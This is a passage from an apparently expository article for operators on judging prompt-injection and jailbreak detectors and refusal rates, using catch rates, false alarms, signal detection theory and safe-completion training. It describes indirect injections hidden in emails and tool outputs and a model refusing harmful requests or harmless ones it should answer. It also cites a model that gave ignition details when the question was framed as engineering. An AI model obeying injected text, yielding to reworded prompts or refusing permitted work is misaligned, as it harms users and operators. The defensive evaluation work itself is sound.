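On the mixed traffic, Llama Guard catches about 25 more attacks than Prompt Guard 2 but raises about 257 more false alarms, so it is worth using if a missed attack does more harm than about ten false alarms. For an agent attacked only through indirect injections, Prompt Guard 2 is better regardless of how much harm each type of error does, because it catches more attacks and raises fewer false alarms. Llama Guard catches more attacks overall only if harmful requests make up at least 14% of the malicious prompts.

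This calculation assumes that the false positive rates will be the same on the agent's traffic. They may not be, because Fomin's benign prompts are mostly instructions and questions, along with old business emails, while an agent may also read web pages and the output of tools. The rates for indirect injections cover attacks in emails, code and tables, but not attacks in tool responses, because neither detector can process the tool definitions. The comparison therefore fits an email assistant better than an agent with many tools.

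The operator could also run both detectors and block whatever either one flags. This would catch between 37 and 65 of the 100 indirect injections and raise between 297 and 337 false alarms, depending on how much the detectors' flags overlap. Fomin doesn't report the overlap, so the operator would have to measure it.

Which detector is best also depends on how many false alarms the deployer can tolerate. Fomin's probe caught more indirect injections than Llama Guard at the same false positive rate of 3.0%. At Prompt Guard 2's false positive rate of 0.4%, though, the probe caught 20.5% of them and Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%.

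*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) reports similar reversals among detectors trained on 694 prompts. One test set combined harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions. A detector based on the language model DeBERTa scored 0.753 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the malicious and benign classes, and one that combined the language model RoBERTa with hand-written rules scored 0.750. But at a 1% false positive rate, the DeBERTa detector caught 34% of the harmful requests and the RoBERTa detector caught 46%.

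AUROC was no better a guide. On the same test set, a detector that combined several models had an AUROC of 0.78 but caught nothing at a 1% false positive rate. A classifier based on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.67 but caught 11% at the same rate.

The study also included LLM Guard, a security toolkit that uses ProtectAI's detector. On a standard set of injections, LLM Guard had a macro-F1 of 0.724, close to the 0.730 scored by the best of the other detectors. On a set that paired injections with NotInject's harmless trigger-word prompts, it caught none of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate and 0.3% of them at a 5% rate. This fits Liu's finding that a detector's results can differ sharply even within one type of attack.

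### When most attacks fail anyway

The formulas so far assume that every missed attack does the same damage. But the model may refuse a malicious prompt that the detector missed. If q is the chance that the model complies with a malicious prompt, the expected loss from allowing a prompt is p × q × C_M.

Multiplying p, the probability that a request is malicious, by the chance that the model would comply can reverse the order of two prompts. Suppose p is 0.99 for a blatant request, but the model would comply only 1% of the time. For a well-disguised request, p is 0.30, and the model would comply 40% of the time if the request is malicious. The products are 0.0099 and 0.12, so the expected harm from allowing the disguised request is about twelve times as high, despite its lower p. The filter that Luo and colleagues tested had this weakness, since it blocked a larger share of the failed attacks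 than of the successful ones.

An operator who wants to prevent harmful output therefore needs to estimate how likely a prompt is to succeed on her own model. If she wants to find people who are trying to misuse the product, p may still be more useful, because a failed attempt is also evidence about the sender.

### Discrimination and willingness to refuse

Operators can also misread a single number when they evaluate a product change. Suppose a new system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to a model) raises the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The model may have become better at recognising harm, or it may be refusing more requests of every kind.

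Signal detection theory separates these explanations using two rates. The hit rate H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and the false alarm rate F is the share of harmless requests it refuses. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion to a position on a normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ (pronounced "d-prime") means the model separates harmful from harmless requests better. The criterion c measures the model's bias against refusing, so a lower value means more refusals.

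| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| More willing to refuse | 98% | 50% | 2 | −1 |
| Better at telling requests apart | 93% | 7% | 3 | 0 |

A benchmark of only harmful requests would rank the second model first, even though that model is no better than the original at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones and refuses half of the harmless ones.

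In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used this method to test 13 language models with 72 system prompts. The prompts belonged to eight families with different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. Each family included vague instructions, explicit instructions, and explicit instructions that also told the model what to do when in doubt.

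The table gives each effect as partial η², the share of variation that a factor explains after the other factors have been accounted for.

| Sample | Family, effect on d′ | Family, effect on c | Clarity, effect on d′ | Clarity, effect on c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models, all available requests | 0.080 | 0.286 | 0.014 | 0.188 |
| Ten open models, the same 850 requests | 0.063 | 0.360 | 0.002 | 0.260 |
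| All 13 models, the same 28 requests | 0.060 | 0.215 | 0.013 | 0.098 |

In every sample, the system prompt affected willingness to refuse much more than discrimination (d′). All 13 models were more willing to refuse when told to prioritise refusing than when told to prioritise answering. Clearer instructions lowered the average criterion from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. The models differed greatly in d′, so an operator who wants better discrimination will probably gain more by changing the model than by rewriting the system prompt.

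There is much less evidence for the three most capable models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because of the cost, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested each on only 28 to 30 requests. Of the 28 requests that all the models shared, just eight were harmful, too few to rank these three reliably.

The larger sample has a different weakness. Two-thirds of its harmful requests come from HarmBench, while all of its harmless requests come from XSTest, so a model could partly separate them by style. The 28 shared requests all come from XSTest and show the same pattern, which suggests that differences in style don't explain the main result.

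### More than two responses

Besides answering or blocking a prompt, an operator may be able to give a limited answer, ignore instructions in outside text, ask the user for clarification or send the prompt to a person. More options don't by themselves require more scores. If there is only one kind of attack, she can set two thresholds on p, as operators do when they review prompts with middling scores and block the highest-scoring ones.

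A single score is not enough when different attacks call for different responses. The penalties below are invented. Refusing an indirect injection has a penalty of 4, the same as refusing a benign prompt, because the user who asked for a summary of an infected email did nothing wrong and loses the summary.

| Response | Benign | Harmful request | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer normally | 0 | 10 | 10 |
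| Give a limited answer | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Ignore instructions in outside text | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Refuse | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If a prompt is equally likely to be benign or a harmful request, a limited answer has the lowest expected loss, 1.5. If another prompt is equally likely to be benign or to contain an injection, the best response is to ignore instructions in the outside text, which has an expected loss of 1.0, compared with 5.5 for a limited answer. Both prompts are 50% likely to be malicious, so a perfectly calibrated maliciousness score would be 0.5 for each, and the operator could not use it to decide which response to choose.

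### Limited answers to dual-use requests

Limited answers are most useful when a request has both legitimate and harmful uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI began training its models to give them. Its earlier models learned to comply or refuse depending on the apparent intent. One of them, o3, gave full technical details for igniting a firework material from a distance when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a reworded prompt asked for the same details more bluntly.

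The newer training teaches a model three kinds of response: a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays general and leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. One grader rates how safe the response is (s) and another how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

When the reward is helpfulness (h) multiplied by safety (s), a fully detailed answer with h = 1 and s = 0.2 earns 0.2, a general one with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6, and a bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1. The model therefore learns to help as far as it safely can. The reward is also a single number, but the graders assess safety and helpfulness separately before combining them.

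Yuan and colleagues tested this on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. A language model labeled each prompt's intent as benign, dual-use or malicious from its text alone. In a controlled comparison, the new training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on the other two kinds. On malicious prompts, the helpfulness of safe answers rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, mostly because the model offered warnings and alternatives instead of only refusing.

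GPT-5, which had the new training, was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in other ways, so the training may not account for the whole gain.

The study also measured how severe the unsafe answers were. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A safe-or-unsafe label would have hidden this difference because it counts all unsafe answers equally.

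Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that intent is "relatively subjective" and that their labels sometimes mark a dual-use prompt as malicious. Adding a middle category makes mistakes less serious, because the model can still help with the harmless part of a request, but it doesn't settle what the sender wants. This approach also depends less on labelling the prompt, since the safety grader judges what the answer would enable.

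### Injections and repeated misuse

For an indirect injection, the best response is usually to complete the user's task and treat the outside text as data. Telling the model to do this may have only a small effect. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, system prompts about isolating outside text raised the share of responses that visibly isolated it from 0.23% to 0.96%. This could understate the effect, because the judge saw only the response and couldn't detect when a model ignored an injected command without saying so.

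Training seems to work better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training against an automated attacker. In OpenAI's own tests, the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a separate set of 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% to 8.5%.

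Repeated misuse warrants a response at the account level. One question about door locks doesn't show whether the sender is a burglar or a homeowner, but a series of conversations might. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of risky cybersecurity requests from accounts OpenAI considers higher-risk, and that its monitoring uses more context for high-risk users. In effect, the same prompt can have a different p depending on who sends it.

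Counting an account's flags can also magnify a detector's biases. Suppose the operator reviews any account with at least five flags in 100 prompts. If each of a harmless user's prompts has a 1% chance of being flagged and the errors are independent, the user has about a 0.3% chance of reaching five flags. If the detector reacts to the user's dialect or profession and the chance per prompt rises to 5%, the user has a 56% chance of reaching five flags. A reviewer who sees only the count would have strong but misleading evidence against this user, and might notice the mistake if they could also see which property triggered each flag.

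### How OpenAI reports its scores

OpenAI's moderation interface, which developers can use to screen text and images, returns an overall flag, plus a separate flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories. The categories include hate, violence, illicit activity and users' stated intent to harm themselves. None covers jailbreaks or prompt injections, so a developer who wants to detect those attack techniques needs another detector.

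As with most detectors, the scores measure confidence and not severity, which enters only through narrower categories, such as harassment that includes threats.

OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies rather than automatic decisions to block. A developer might start with the overall flag, then use the category scores to decide which cases need human review. OpenAI warns that developers may have to recalibrate these policies when it updates the underlying model.

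The categories differ in accuracy. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports an area under the precision-recall curve ranging from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. This measure summarises how many flagged items are correct and how many true cases the model finds. It tends to be lower for rarer categories, so the gap may not come entirely from the model. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that a model score of 0.8 is equally reliable in both categories.

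The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* also gives separate results for how often the model responds safely in each category of harm, and for unnecessary refusals, jailbreaks, direct injections and indirect injections. These tests cover the model without the classifiers that OpenAI adds in its products, so they provide little evidence of how well those classifiers work. They also don't measure how malicious individual prompts are.

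### The costs of several scores

Each additional score needs its own threshold, and the false alarms add up. If an operator blocks a prompt whenever any of 13 scores exceeds its threshold, and each score has a false positive rate of 0.5%, the overall rate could be as high as 6.5%. If the errors are independent, it will be about 6.3%. To keep the overall rate below 1% however much the errors overlap, she would have to keep each score's rate below 0.08%, and each score would then catch fewer attacks.

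She also has less data for each score. With 600 labelled malicious prompts, a measured catch rate of 80% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If she divides the prompts equally among six kinds of attack, the standard error at the same catch rate is about 4 points for each kind. Rare attacks, which may be the most harmful, will often have too few examples for her to set a threshold confidently.

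Using several scores also makes audits harder, because an auditor has to check every score, the rule that combines them and any differences between languages or groups of users. The auditor has to repeat much of this work after an update to the detector. An operator with many scores also has more opportunities to publicise the flattering ones.

Separate scores are worth these drawbacks only if they measure different things. The operator can check this by testing the scores on prompts that vary intent, technique and wording independently.

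A deployer who has to either answer or block each prompt will still need to combine the scores into one number. She can weight them by her own traffic and by how serious each kind of error is for her only if the detector reports them separately.

### Which decisions need more than one score

| Decision | Is one score enough? | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Block or allow prompts when one kind of attack matters and traffic is stable | Yes | A threshold tested on her own traffic |
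| Block or allow prompts when several kinds of attack matter | Yes, if the score reflects her costs and mix of attacks | New weights when either changes |
| Send suspicious prompts to a slower check | Usually | A second check that can tell the kinds of attack apart |
| Choose a detector for a new product | No | Catch rates for each kind of attack, at a false positive rate she can accept |
| Choose between a limited answer, isolating outside text and refusing | No | Separate estimates of harmful intent and injection |
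| Predict whether an attack will succeed | Only if the score was trained on outcomes | Results for the model she uses |
| Restrict an account | No | The account's history and the reason for each flag |
| Decide whether a new system prompt improves safety | No | Refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests |
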